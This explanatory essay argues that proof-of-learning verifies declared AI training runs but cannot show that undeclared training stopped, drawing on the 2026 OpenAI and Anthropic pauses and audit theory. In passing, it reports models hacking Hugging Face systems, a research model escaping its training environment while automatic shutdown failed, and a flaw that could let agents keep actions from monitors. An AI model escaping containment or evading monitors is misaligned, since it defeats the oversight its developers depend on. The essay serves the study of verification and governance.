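# Why proof-of-learning shows that training was done but not that training was withheld

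## The claim that training has stopped, and the evidence a developer can offer

Proof-of-learning is a protocol that lets a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) show that it did the computing that produced a given model. The developer keeps a record of the work, and a checker repeats parts of it to see whether the results match. Verifying a pause in training instead requires evidence that the developer did no training beyond what it declared. This difference became a practical matter in the summer of 2026, when two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that they had stopped some of their training and the public had little evidence beyond their statements.

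### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter for general readers, the company described reinforcement learning as a training method that uses feedback to improve how models behave. Two events led to the pause. In July, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Early evidence then suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk rules. Deutscher (2026) explained in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in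 well-defended systems without human help.

The pause was partial. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads that did not yet meet new security rules stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Astra training and evaluation that met the rules could go ahead. Smaller-scale training also continued so that the company could study how the models behaved and test its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping."

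An outsider could check almost none of this. OpenAI did not say how many chips were affected or how large the smaller runs were, and it named nobody outside the company who had confirmed the pause. It did promise a technical report on the Hugging Face incident and said that it intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed. An article in the Chinese business press, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), collected doubts from online commenters. Some asked what evidence users could see, other than OpenAI's own judgment, that the safety work was complete. One wondered whether laboratories might start to cite safety whenever a training run had gone badly, and 刘 added that it is hard to tell from outside whether a pause is for safety or because a run went badly. New releases could not soon confirm the pause either, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected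 new models soon and said that the slowdown would affect later ones.

Axios reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at first argued that its guardrails already prevented the sort of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents that came to light in late July. Again, the public learned of the pause from the company after the fact. Anthropic said that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, would review the incidents, which is different from confirming that the training had stopped.

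OpenAI announced a further halt on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. The halt covered training, evaluations, and running the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI linked it to an incident on September 20, in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A run can therefore continue after its shutdown mechanism should have ended it,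 even when nobody means to deceive.

OpenAI announced that it had resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (October 23, 2026). Before resuming, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI both set the condition for resuming and judged when it had met that condition. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but both said they had not verified the fixes. The review examined how well OpenAI watched its agents, and even a flawless review of that kind could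 leave a group unaware of which training runs were under way.

The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed during the September halt has the same limitation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A developer can use such a document to argue that a known run is safe, but it provides no evidence about a run that nobody documented.

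People inside and outside AI companies have asked for something firmer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. What it would take to verify pacing depends on what training physically consists of.

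### What a training run is

A model is, in the main, a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights determine what output the model gives for an input, and training is the process that sets them. The developer feeds the model a batch of data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and calculates for every weight which way a small change would reduce the error. Then it shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. One such shift is a gradient step, and in its simplest form it reads

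w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, g(t) for the gradient (the calculated directions of change) on the current batch, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. A large run repeats this step a great many times, and each step starts from the weights that the previous one left behind. The order of the data therefore matters, as do the settings.

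Every so often the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Developers keep checkpoints mainly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, but each one is also a working model that anyone who has it can run or train further. The training transcript is the full record of the run, made up of the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints.

Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. When a customer types a question into a chatbot, chips run inference to produce the answer. The same kinds of chips can also do training.

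Reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue in August, combines inference with weight updates. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference. A grader scores the attempts, and a gradient step then makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For much of a run, the chips do work that closely resembles serving customers, except that the results are used to update the weights.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model from scratch takes six FLOP per weight per token (a word or piece of a word) of data. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would finish in a little over 17 days. It could complete about four fifths of the run in two weeks, so a developer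 that secretly kept training through a two-week pause would gain a good deal. Further training of an existing model can take far less computing, so it is harder to rule out.

### Hashes and commitments

Checkpoints are large and commercially valuable, so a developer will not share them just to support its claim. Hashes partly solve this problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, 64 characters long in one widely used standard. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as a given file.

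A developer can make a hash commitment by publishing the fingerprint of a checkpoint on the first day of a pause. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but if the developer later shows the file to an inspector, the inspector can recompute the fingerprint and check whether the file is the one from the first day.

A commitment can show that a file has not been changed since the developer committed to it, but not that its contents are true, because a developer can commit to a false log just as it can to an accurate one. The commitment also covers only the files that the developer chose to include.

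### Three claims that sound alike

In work on verification, the prover is the party making the claim, here the developer or the state behind it, and the verifier checks the claim without taking the prover's word for it. The verifier's task is harder with some provers than others. A common assumption is that the prover is a covert adversary, meaning that it will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant. A check on such a prover can miss some violations as long as discovery is likely enough to deter cheating. The assumption seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to lose. Nolan noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when they announced their pauses. The assumption fits less well for a prover that would break an agreement openly once it was far enough ahead.

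A prover that says it has paused might mean any of three things.

"This model has not changed" is a claim about one file. The verifier computes the file's fingerprint at the start and end of the pause, and if the two match, nobody has altered that file. The verifier needs access to the file itself, because a fingerprint reported by the prover is only another claim. Even a match doesn't rule out training, because a developer can leave the original untouched and train a copy.

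"We trained this model as we say" is a claim about the history of one model, namely that training on the stated data, in the stated order and with the stated settings, produced its weights. To support this claim, the prover can offer its training transcript, with hash commitments to the checkpoints, and the verifier can recompute a sample of the steps.

"We trained nothing else" is a claim about everything the prover did in a certain period, not about a single file or run. It covers all the chips the prover could use, including any the verifier doesn't know about.

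A prover's declaration of its training is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the prover should have declared. If a developer declares two runs that took place exactly as described but omits a third in another building, its declaration is correct but incomplete. The omitted run is undeclared training, which means any training in the period that the prover has not reported to the verifier.

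A developer that says it has paused training is claiming that it trained nothing beyond what it disclosed. In August, OpenAI could have proved that every model it was serving to customers was unchanged, and could have documented every gradient step of its smaller runs, but neither would have shown that its largest run was on hold. An outsider would have needed to know what the chips reserved for that run were doing and whether the run had moved to other chips.

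### Three forms of pause

How much a verifier must find out depends on what the pause still permits.

If a developer turns off all its chips, a verifier only has to check whether each machine is running. Electricity use can largely show this, and the verifier need not learn anything about the developer's models or data. However, the shutdown also takes the developer's services offline. Neither company tried this in 2026.

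If a pause allows inference, the chips keep running to serve products, so activity is weak evidence of training. The verifier has to establish what kind of work the chips are doing. This is difficult with reinforcement learning because so much of it is inference. Fingerprints of the models in service can show that those models stayed the same, but not that the chips did nothing besides run them.

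Where some training is allowed, the verifier also needs a list of the permitted runs, a limit on the size of each, evidence that each run was what the prover declared, and evidence that the list is complete. OpenAI's August pause, for example, let smaller runs go ahead while the largest waited. The September halt is harder to classify because it covered evaluations and some inference as well as training, yet TechSpot and Condon describe it as a halt for the latest or most capable models, which leaves work on other models outside its terms. A verifier would first have had to ask OpenAI which models the halt covered.

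Proof-of-learning tests a developer's claim that it trained a model in the way it describes, so it can test the permitted runs on such a list. Evidence that the developer trained nothing else has to come from the rest of its computing, through a count of the chips, checks on what they are doing, and searches for undeclared chips.

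## Checking a proof-of-learning step by step

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes the protocol for two situations, neither of which involves a pause. In one, someone obtains a copy of a model and claims to have trained it, and the real owner has to convince a court or another authority that the claim is false. In the other, a company pays outsiders to carry out part of a training run and wants to know that they did the computing correctly. In both cases, the dishonest party has done less training than it claims.

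In proof-of-learning, the prover keeps a record of the training run that lets the verifier repeat short stretches of it. This avoids two problems with repeating the whole run and comparing the two models. A full repeat would take about as much computation as the original run, and small rounding differences would keep the two models from matching.

### Making the record

The record has four parts:

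- checkpoints, which the prover saves every k steps
- data indices, which list the training examples in each batch, in order
- data signatures, which are fingerprints of those examples
- settings, including the learning rate, the layout of the model's layers and the optimizer (the exact rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights)

The prover fills in the record as it trains. It first draws random starting weights and notes how it drew them. At every step it logs the indices, the data signature and the settings, and after every k steps it also saves the weights. After the run, it encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes the signature with a date. The dated signature prevents anyone who later copies the record from claiming to have published it first.

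The data signatures matter most when the training data is private. The prover can then hold the data back until the verifier asks for particular batches. Since the prover committed to the signatures earlier, it can't invent data afterwards to fit the checkpoints.

Developers save checkpoints anyway, so the record adds little work to training, but it does take up space. Its size is roughly

(E × S / k) × |W|

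where E is the number of epochs (passes through the training data), S the number of steps in each epoch, and |W| the size of one set of weights.

### Rechecking the largest updates

The verifier then works through the record as follows:

1. It decrypts the record and checks where the run began.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. In each epoch, it picks the Q intervals in which the weights moved furthest.
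4. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, obtains the data, checks the data against the signatures, and carries out the k training steps itself.
5. It compares its own result, W′, with the checkpoint in the record, W. The interval passes if the distance between them, d(W′, W), is no greater than a tolerance δ. If any interval fails, the verifier rejects the proof.

The verifier starts with the largest updates because a record pieced together from unrelated runs tends to contain a conspicuous jump, whereas honest training moves the weights in small steps. When Jia and colleagues tested such records, the jump was much larger than any honest update. Rechecking the single largest step in each epoch would have found it, while rechecking the same number of steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of doing so. Jia and colleagues acknowledged that a prover who knew how many updates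 the verifier would check might be able to get around this rule, and they suggested checking more updates and adding some random ones.

### Why the match is only approximate

Even an honest prover's checkpoints will differ slightly from the verifier's. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. An AI chip does thousands of additions in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run and between types of chip. This variation is called nondeterminism. Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences build up over a long run.

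Jia and colleagues measured the effect on two small image classifiers, each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. They expressed the distance between two sets of weights relative to the distance between models from separate runs. When they repeated the smaller classifier's whole run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, the distance between the new and original final weights was 0.955, so comparing the final weights could hardly have distinguished an honest rerun from a different model. When they repeated single steps, starting each time from the recorded weights, the distance was only 0.001.

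The verifier therefore has to check short intervals. δ must be larger than the biggest error an honest prover would produce and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. That range depends on the chips, the model, the data and the checkpoint interval, so someone has to calibrate δ before the check begins. For the two classifiers, saving weights about once an epoch, as many developers already do, kept an honest prover's error well below the distance between unrelated models.

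Software settings that force a fixed order of operations helped less. They cut the whole-run error for the smaller classifier from 0.955 to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not reduce the error for the larger classifier.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that, because of the tolerance, a passing check shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, not that the recorded step produces exactly that checkpoint.

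### Checking where the run began

The rechecked intervals show that the weights changed plausibly from one checkpoint to the next, but not where the first checkpoint came from. Someone with a stolen model could train it a little further, record those steps honestly, and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization.

To rule this out, the verifier tests whether the starting weights look like a random draw from the distribution the prover states. Developers usually use one of a few standard distributions, such as a bell curve of a certain width. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the values in each layer with the stated distribution and calculates how likely a random draw from it would be to differ at least as much as these values do. If the probability for any layer falls below a threshold, the verifier rejects the proof. With a threshold of 1%, on average the smaller classifier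 failed the test after seven training steps and the larger one after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing.

Many models don't have a random start because their developers build them from earlier models. The prover must then also supply a proof for each earlier model in the chain, back to one that had a random start. The reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI put on hold in August would need such a chain, because that kind of training begins with an existing model. Each link adds to the risk that an honest proof will fail by accident. If every proof has a 99% chance of passing, a chain of ten will pass about 90% of the time.

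### The two cost conditions

Jia and colleagues required two things of any such scheme, both stated as averages:

cost of verifying ≤ cost of training

cost of training ≤ cost of faking

The verifier can meet the first condition by choosing how many intervals to recheck. The second condition is harder to guarantee because it must hold for every method of faking, including those nobody has thought of yet. A forger who trains a model from scratch does not violate it, because that forger has done the work.

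One conceivable shortcut is to calculate backwards from the finished weights to a random start. This seems to take a lot of computation with the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD repeats the gradient step described earlier, using a randomly chosen batch of data each time. Going forwards, the developer knows the current weights, w(t), and calculates the gradient from them.

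A forger working backwards knows only the next weights, w(t+1), and has to find w(t). The gradient depends on w(t), so the unknown appears twice in the equation for the step, and no formula for solving it is known. The forger has to guess w(t), calculate the gradient there, and correct the guess. Each guess takes at least as much computation as a step of ordinary training. The path must also end at weights that pass the test for a random start. When Jia and colleagues ran 50 steps backwards, the weights they reached failed that test by a wide margin.

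They could only conjecture that running SGD backwards is difficult, because they knew of no way to prove it. The conjecture also covers only methods that solve this equation numerically, so even a proof would not rule out other shortcuts.

### A worked example

If a language model has 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, a checkpoint of the weights takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). If the run has 100,000 steps and the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the record contains 1,000 checkpoints, or 140 terabytes (TB). A real record would be larger, because widely used optimizers also keep running averages for every weight, and the verifier needs those to restart the run in the same state.

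Suppose the run passes through its data once and the verifier rechecks the ten largest intervals. The verifier repeats 10 × 100 = 1,000 steps, or 1% of the run, and needs to see about 1% of the training data. If the run made many passes, the verifier would see much more of the data. Rechecking 3% of the steps in each of 200 passes, for example, would show it nearly all the data.

Rechecking one percent of a large run still takes a lot of computing. If the original run used 10,000 chips for 17 days, the recheck would take about four hours on the same cluster, or 17 days on 100 chips. The verifier would also hold decrypted copies of the developer's weights, which few developers would hand over willingly.

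The prover could save a checkpoint every ten steps instead. Rounding errors would build up over fewer steps, so the verifier could use a smaller δ, and it would rerun only 100 steps to check ten intervals. But the record would grow to 1,400 TB.

If the verifier checks ten of 1,000 intervals at random and a tenth of all intervals are false, it will miss every false one about 35% of the time. If only one interval is false, the verifier will miss it 99% of the time. Checking the intervals with the largest updates works better than random selection only if the false intervals tend to be among them.

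### Forgeries and the open problem

Later research found that the second condition, that forging a proof takes at least as much work as training, doesn't hold in general. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, cite several studies showing that a dishonest prover can forge these proofs, and they trace the weakness to errors from nondeterminism. Jia and colleagues counted a forgery as dishonest only if it took less work than the training it claimed to document, so a successful one means that forging can take less work than they had argued. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list proof-of-learning among the unsolved problems of verification. A related method, proof-of-training-data, resists several of the known forgeries.

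A valid proof-of-learning in its original form is decent evidence against a careless or poorly informed cheat, but much weaker evidence against a developer or state with skilled staff and a strong reason to deceive. Since 2021, researchers have tried to strengthen it mainly by removing the tolerance, relying on secure hardware, or replacing the recheck with a cryptographic proof.

### Exact recomputation

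A verifier that can reproduce every number exactly needs no tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact reproduction even when the prover and the verifier used different types of chip. Both sides calculate with more digits than the finished model needs and round the result after each layer. The chips disagree only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two rounded values that one chip would round up and the other down. The prover logs which way it rounded, and the verifier follows the log in these close cases.

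Once the numbers match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes instead of weights. Each side puts the hashes of its checkpoints into a Merkle tree, which combines them into a single top hash. If the top hashes match, all the checkpoints match. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes lower in the tree, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint that differs. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then has to examine only one short interval.

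Srivastava and colleagues tried the method on three types of Nvidia chip. They trained a 23-million-weight image classifier from scratch and further trained the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. The results matched exactly for every pair of chip types. Training took the prover 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the verifier 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the rounding log took up about 20 MB per step, compared with 2.78 GB for saving the weights at every step.

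But in this scheme the verifier repeats the entire run, so it needs about as much computing as the prover. Every large model has to be trained across many chips, a case that Srivastava and colleagues left for future work. The model in the worked example is about 600 times the size of the GPT-2 they used.

An exact match is easier to achieve when both sides have the same type of chip. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that making training fully repeatable lengthened each step by 1.6% to 8.2% for a language model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The slowdown grew with the length of the text the model processed at once. One common way of dividing a model among the chips in a server was harder to make repeatable. The available settings slowed communication between the chips by 64% to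 89%, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that special-purpose software could avoid most of this loss. For some runs, a verifier with the right chips could therefore already insist on an exact match, with a slowdown that a developer might accept.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the verifier's work by moving most of the checking to the prover's machines. A small program runs alongside the training and records short fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the data for every update. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. The verifier can check the finished certificate on a single processor core. Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For a model with about 2 billion weights, divided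 between two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The method performs best when the model is divided in this way.

Random replay usually catches widespread falsification but rarely catches a single false update. When the program repeats 1% of the updates, the replays alone would miss a single false update 99% of the time, all of 100 false updates about 37% of the time, and all of 500 less than 1% of the time.

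The weak point is the checking program, because it runs on a machine that the prover controls. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to make it hard to alter or imitate, but they call it an engineering assumption that the prover can't do either. That assumption may well be good enough for their main aim, which is to make research papers more trustworthy. A government checking a rival's largest training runs would have much less reason to accept it.

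### Trusted hardware

A chip maker can protect the checking program in hardware rather than hide it in software. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor. It shields a program from the machine's owner and issues a signed statement of which program ran. In principle, such chips could sign a record of a training run as it happens, so nobody would need to repeat any of the run to check it.

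In practice, the protection has been too weak and too limited for this job. Srivastava and colleagues note that it slows the chip down, and that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one chip defeats all the guarantees. Reuel and colleagues found that most versions for AI chips did not work across several chips in a cluster. They also noted that independent researchers had hardly tested these versions, while tests of similar features in ordinary processors had revealed many potential vulnerabilities.

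Two years later, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, described similar problems. The verifier has to trust the companies that design and make the chip, and how they look after its keys. Existing versions of this hardware typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which is a serious drawback when the prover keeps the chips in its own building. They also generally don't suit large-scale training of the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

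### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a certain training procedure, applied to certain data, produced certain weights. The developer commits to the data and weights in advance. The verifier then checks a short proof without repeating the training or seeing the data or weights, so the developer can keep its model secret.

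The difficulty is that the prover has to translate the arithmetic of training into equations and prove that they hold, which takes vastly more computing than the arithmetic itself. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, observe that existing protocols prove the whole process, from the data and a random seed to the final model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that this is much harder than proving inference because training runs are long, each step depends on the last, and they take orders of magnitude more computing.

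*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that can prove a run of any number of steps. Srivastava and colleagues report that proving one step takes 22 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million weights and a batch of 16 images. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report about 15 minutes. At the faster rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and the model in the worked example is 7,000 times larger than the classifier.

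Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every gradient calculation for a large language model with current techniques. Instead, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. For the operations they measured, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. Although the paper's title calls this a proof of training, it shows what a finished model can do and does not show how the developer trained it.

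Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving samples of the training itself. Before the run, the prover would commit to its procedure, data and starting weights. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results from every layer, while devices controlled by the auditor recorded the traffic between machines. The auditor could then pick a step, and the prover would run it again and prove that randomly chosen numbers in it were correct. If an error affected at least 1% of the entries in a large table of results, the chance of missing it after checking 4,605 of them would be at most about 1 in 10²⁰.

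The sampling cuts the cost of a proof by a factor of about 82,000. Even so, proving one complete step of a model with 405 billion weights would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 chips. An auditor would therefore ask for very few complete steps. In one example, a run of 100,000 steps costs $100 million, and the auditor requests proofs of ten complete steps and about 10,600 smaller pieces. These proofs would cost about $326,000. The measures needed during training would add 2% to 10% to the cost of the run, mostly to make the calculations repeatable.

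Apart from the cost of repeatability, these figures are mostly estimates for a system that does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible within about 36 months, by mid-2029, but they list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the kind of arithmetic that AI chips use, which nobody had yet done. If that turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The three-year estimate seems optimistic because it depends on solving so many problems.

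Others are planning on the assumption that recomputation will be ready before zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the verifier examine randomly chosen records on computers with no outside network connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are its tentative fallback, "if and when they mature".

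The 36-month estimate also applies only to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, and only to models that use all their weights for every word. Many leading models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Proofs for those models would need further research, as would proofs for runs that span several data centers and for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI said it had paused in August.

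## Why a valid proof leaves other training open

Suppose researchers solved all of these problems, so that proofs of training needed few resources, worked for every kind of model and were impossible to forge. A developer could then prove that it had trained a particular model in a particular way, but someone checking compliance with a pause would still not know whether the developer had trained anything else.

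### Two opposite lies

Proof-of-learning guards against people who overstate how much training they did, whereas a developer that breaks a pause understates it. The two situations differ in almost everything that matters to a verifier:

| | Proof-of-learning | Verifying a pause |
|---|---|---|
| What the liar claims | More training than it did | Less training than it did |
| Whether the liar has paid for the training | No, or only for part of it | Yes, in full |
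| Who holds the secret records of the training | The real trainer | The liar |
| Whether the holder wants the verifier to see them | Yes, because they support its claim | No, because they would expose it |
| What the verifier must rule out | That someone produced the record with less work than training takes | That the developer did any training it didn't declare |

Proof-of-learning relies on the liar not knowing the random details of the original run: the starting weights, the order of the batches, the random seeds and tiny hardware errors. Without them, the liar can't easily retrace the path to the finished model. Jia and colleagues assume that it has everything else, including the finished weights, the model's architecture, the settings and the whole training dataset, which it may alter. A developer that broke a pause has the random details too, because it did the training.

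The second cost condition, that faking a proof must cost at least as much as training, doesn't help either. It deters only liars who want to avoid the cost of training, and a pause-breaker has already paid to train the model it wanted. The pause-breaker can hide the run by keeping the true record to itself, so it needs no fake proof. Making forgery more expensive would therefore not make hiding a run more expensive.

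Shavit (2023) adapted proof-of-learning to a prover that did the training but lies about it, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs. In this version, called proof-of-training-transcript, the verifier already has a piece of a model's weights, captured on one of the prover's chips, and asks for the training transcript that produced them. The prover knows the true transcript and may use more computing time than the original run, perhaps twice as much, to construct a false one. A scheme is "F-hard" if no method using less than F computing time can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that the verifier would very probably accept. Shavit thought proof-of-training-transcript was strictly harder to achieve than proof-of-learning and left it as an open problem.

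Such a scheme would catch a developer that lied about the data or settings behind the captured weights. But the definition starts from those weights, so the scheme can't help with a run from which the verifier has captured no weights.

### The subset argument

Imagine two developers. One did only run A, which the pause allows and which it declared. The other did run A in exactly the same way and also did a secret run, B. Let S(A) be everything the first developer could show a verifier, and S(A, B) everything the second could show. The second developer has every record that the first one has, as well as the records of B, and it can leave out whatever it likes. So

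S(A) ⊆ S(A, B)

which means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

The verifier needs a rule for deciding what evidence to accept. The rule is useful only if the honest developer can pass, so S(A) must contain some bundle of evidence, e, that the verifier would accept. But e is also in S(A, B), so the pause-breaker can submit the same bundle, and the verifier has no grounds for treating it differently. Any rule that lets the honest developer pass therefore lets the pause-breaker pass too.

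Better cryptography would not change this result, because everything in e is already genuine. Randomness in the check doesn't help either, because if an honest developer passes with probability p, a pause-breaker that behaves the same way also passes with probability p. For example, a check that wrongly fails 1% of honest developers will pass 99% of the pause-breakers that imitate them.

A perfect proof of run A should therefore not change anyone's opinion about whether run B took place. A verifier who put the chance of a secret run at one in ten before seeing the proof should keep it there afterwards, because the developer would have presented the same proof either way. This check would not deter a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to go on looking compliant.

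Economists have studied the same problem in contracts and lawsuits. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, use the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. He can prove that he found it by showing it. But he can't prove that he didn't, because he could be hiding the coin and nobody can search every place where he might have put it. Similarly, a developer can prove that it did a training run but not that it did no others in secret.

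Bull and Watson generalize this to a rule that one kind of party can pass itself off as another if and only if it has all the evidence that the other could show. The rule applies when each party has a most complete set of evidence to present, for instance because it can show any combination of its documents. They also prove that, under the same condition, several rounds of questioning achieve nothing that a single round could not. Follow-up questions would not help a verifier tell the two developers apart, because the second developer can answer each one as the first would have.

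Their work builds on Green and Laffont (1986), *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, which studied people whose possible claims depend on the truth about them. One of its conditions is that the possible lies are nested. If one person can pose as a second, and the second can pose as a third, then the first can also pose as the third. Training runs fit this pattern. A developer that did runs A, B and C can pose as one that did only A and B, or only A. If nobody can forge proofs, a developer that did only A can't pose as either of the others. Secure proofs therefore prevent developers from claiming more training than they did, but developers can still claim less.

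The subset argument rests on two assumptions: the developer can show the same evidence about run A even if it also does run B, and the verifier sees only what the developer chooses to show. Both hold for proof-of-learning, because the verifier can't learn from a valid proof how many other chips the developer has or what they were used for. Evidence can verify a pause only if at least one of these assumptions fails.

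### Lower and upper bounds

The same problem appears when a verifier tries to add up the training. Let T be all the training the developer did during the pause, measured in FLOP, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sizes of the separate runs that it has proved took place in that period. Then

F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ ≤ T

The proofs set a lower bound on T. A pause, or a limit on training, needs an upper bound.

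Suppose an agreement allows 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and the developer proves three runs that add up to 6 × 10²³. The developer's total might be 6 × 10²³, which is within the limit, or 6 × 10²⁴, which is six times the limit. Proving a fourth run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP raises the lower bound on the total to 8 × 10²³ but still sets no upper bound. More proofs could show that the developer went over the limit, but a developer that has gone over it has no reason to provide them.

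To get an upper bound on hidden computing, the verifier also has to know how much computing the developer could have done in total. Subtracting the verified work from that total gives the bound.

An early step in Shavit's proposal is for companies to publish hashes of the training transcripts of their large runs and help each other check them. Shavit warned that this "would not prove the companies *hadn't also* trained undisclosed models". The step would still be useful practice, because it would show the checks were feasible and encourage an industry standard for disclosure.

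### How auditors look for omissions

Financial auditors face the same difficulty, and their standards address it. A company that publishes its accounts claims, among other things, that every entry is real and that nothing is missing. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, calls the first claim "existence or occurrence" and the second "completeness". These correspond closely to the correctness and completeness of a developer's declaration.

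Suppose a company lists 200 unpaid bills totaling $2 million but omits another for $500,000. An auditor could check 20 of the listed bills, or all 200, and find every one correct. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, states that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. A larger sample won't help, because the procedure is wrong for the purpose. The standard distinguishes this risk from the risk of an unrepresentative sample, and notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a serious error.

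The auditor has to sample from a source in which the missing item would appear. The auditor can look for unpaid bills missing from the company's list by examining payments made after the end of the year. If the company paid $500,000 in January for goods it received in December, the bill should have been on the list. The auditor can look for missing sales by checking whether each shipment in the shipping documents appears in the accounts.

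IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2022), the Irish version of an international standard on audit evidence, calls this the direction of testing. Testing the recorded debts is relevant if the auditor suspects that the company has exaggerated what it owes, but not if the auditor suspects that it has understated its debts. In that case, the auditor should look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements.

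Rechecking a proof-of-learning tests only the training runs that the developer declared. A verifier that repeats all of a declared run, instead of 1% of it, will be more certain that the run was real but no more certain that the developer declared every run. To check for undeclared runs, the verifier has to start from evidence that the developer did not write for the verification, such as delivery records for the developer's chips, its electricity meter readings, or invoices from companies that rent it computing.

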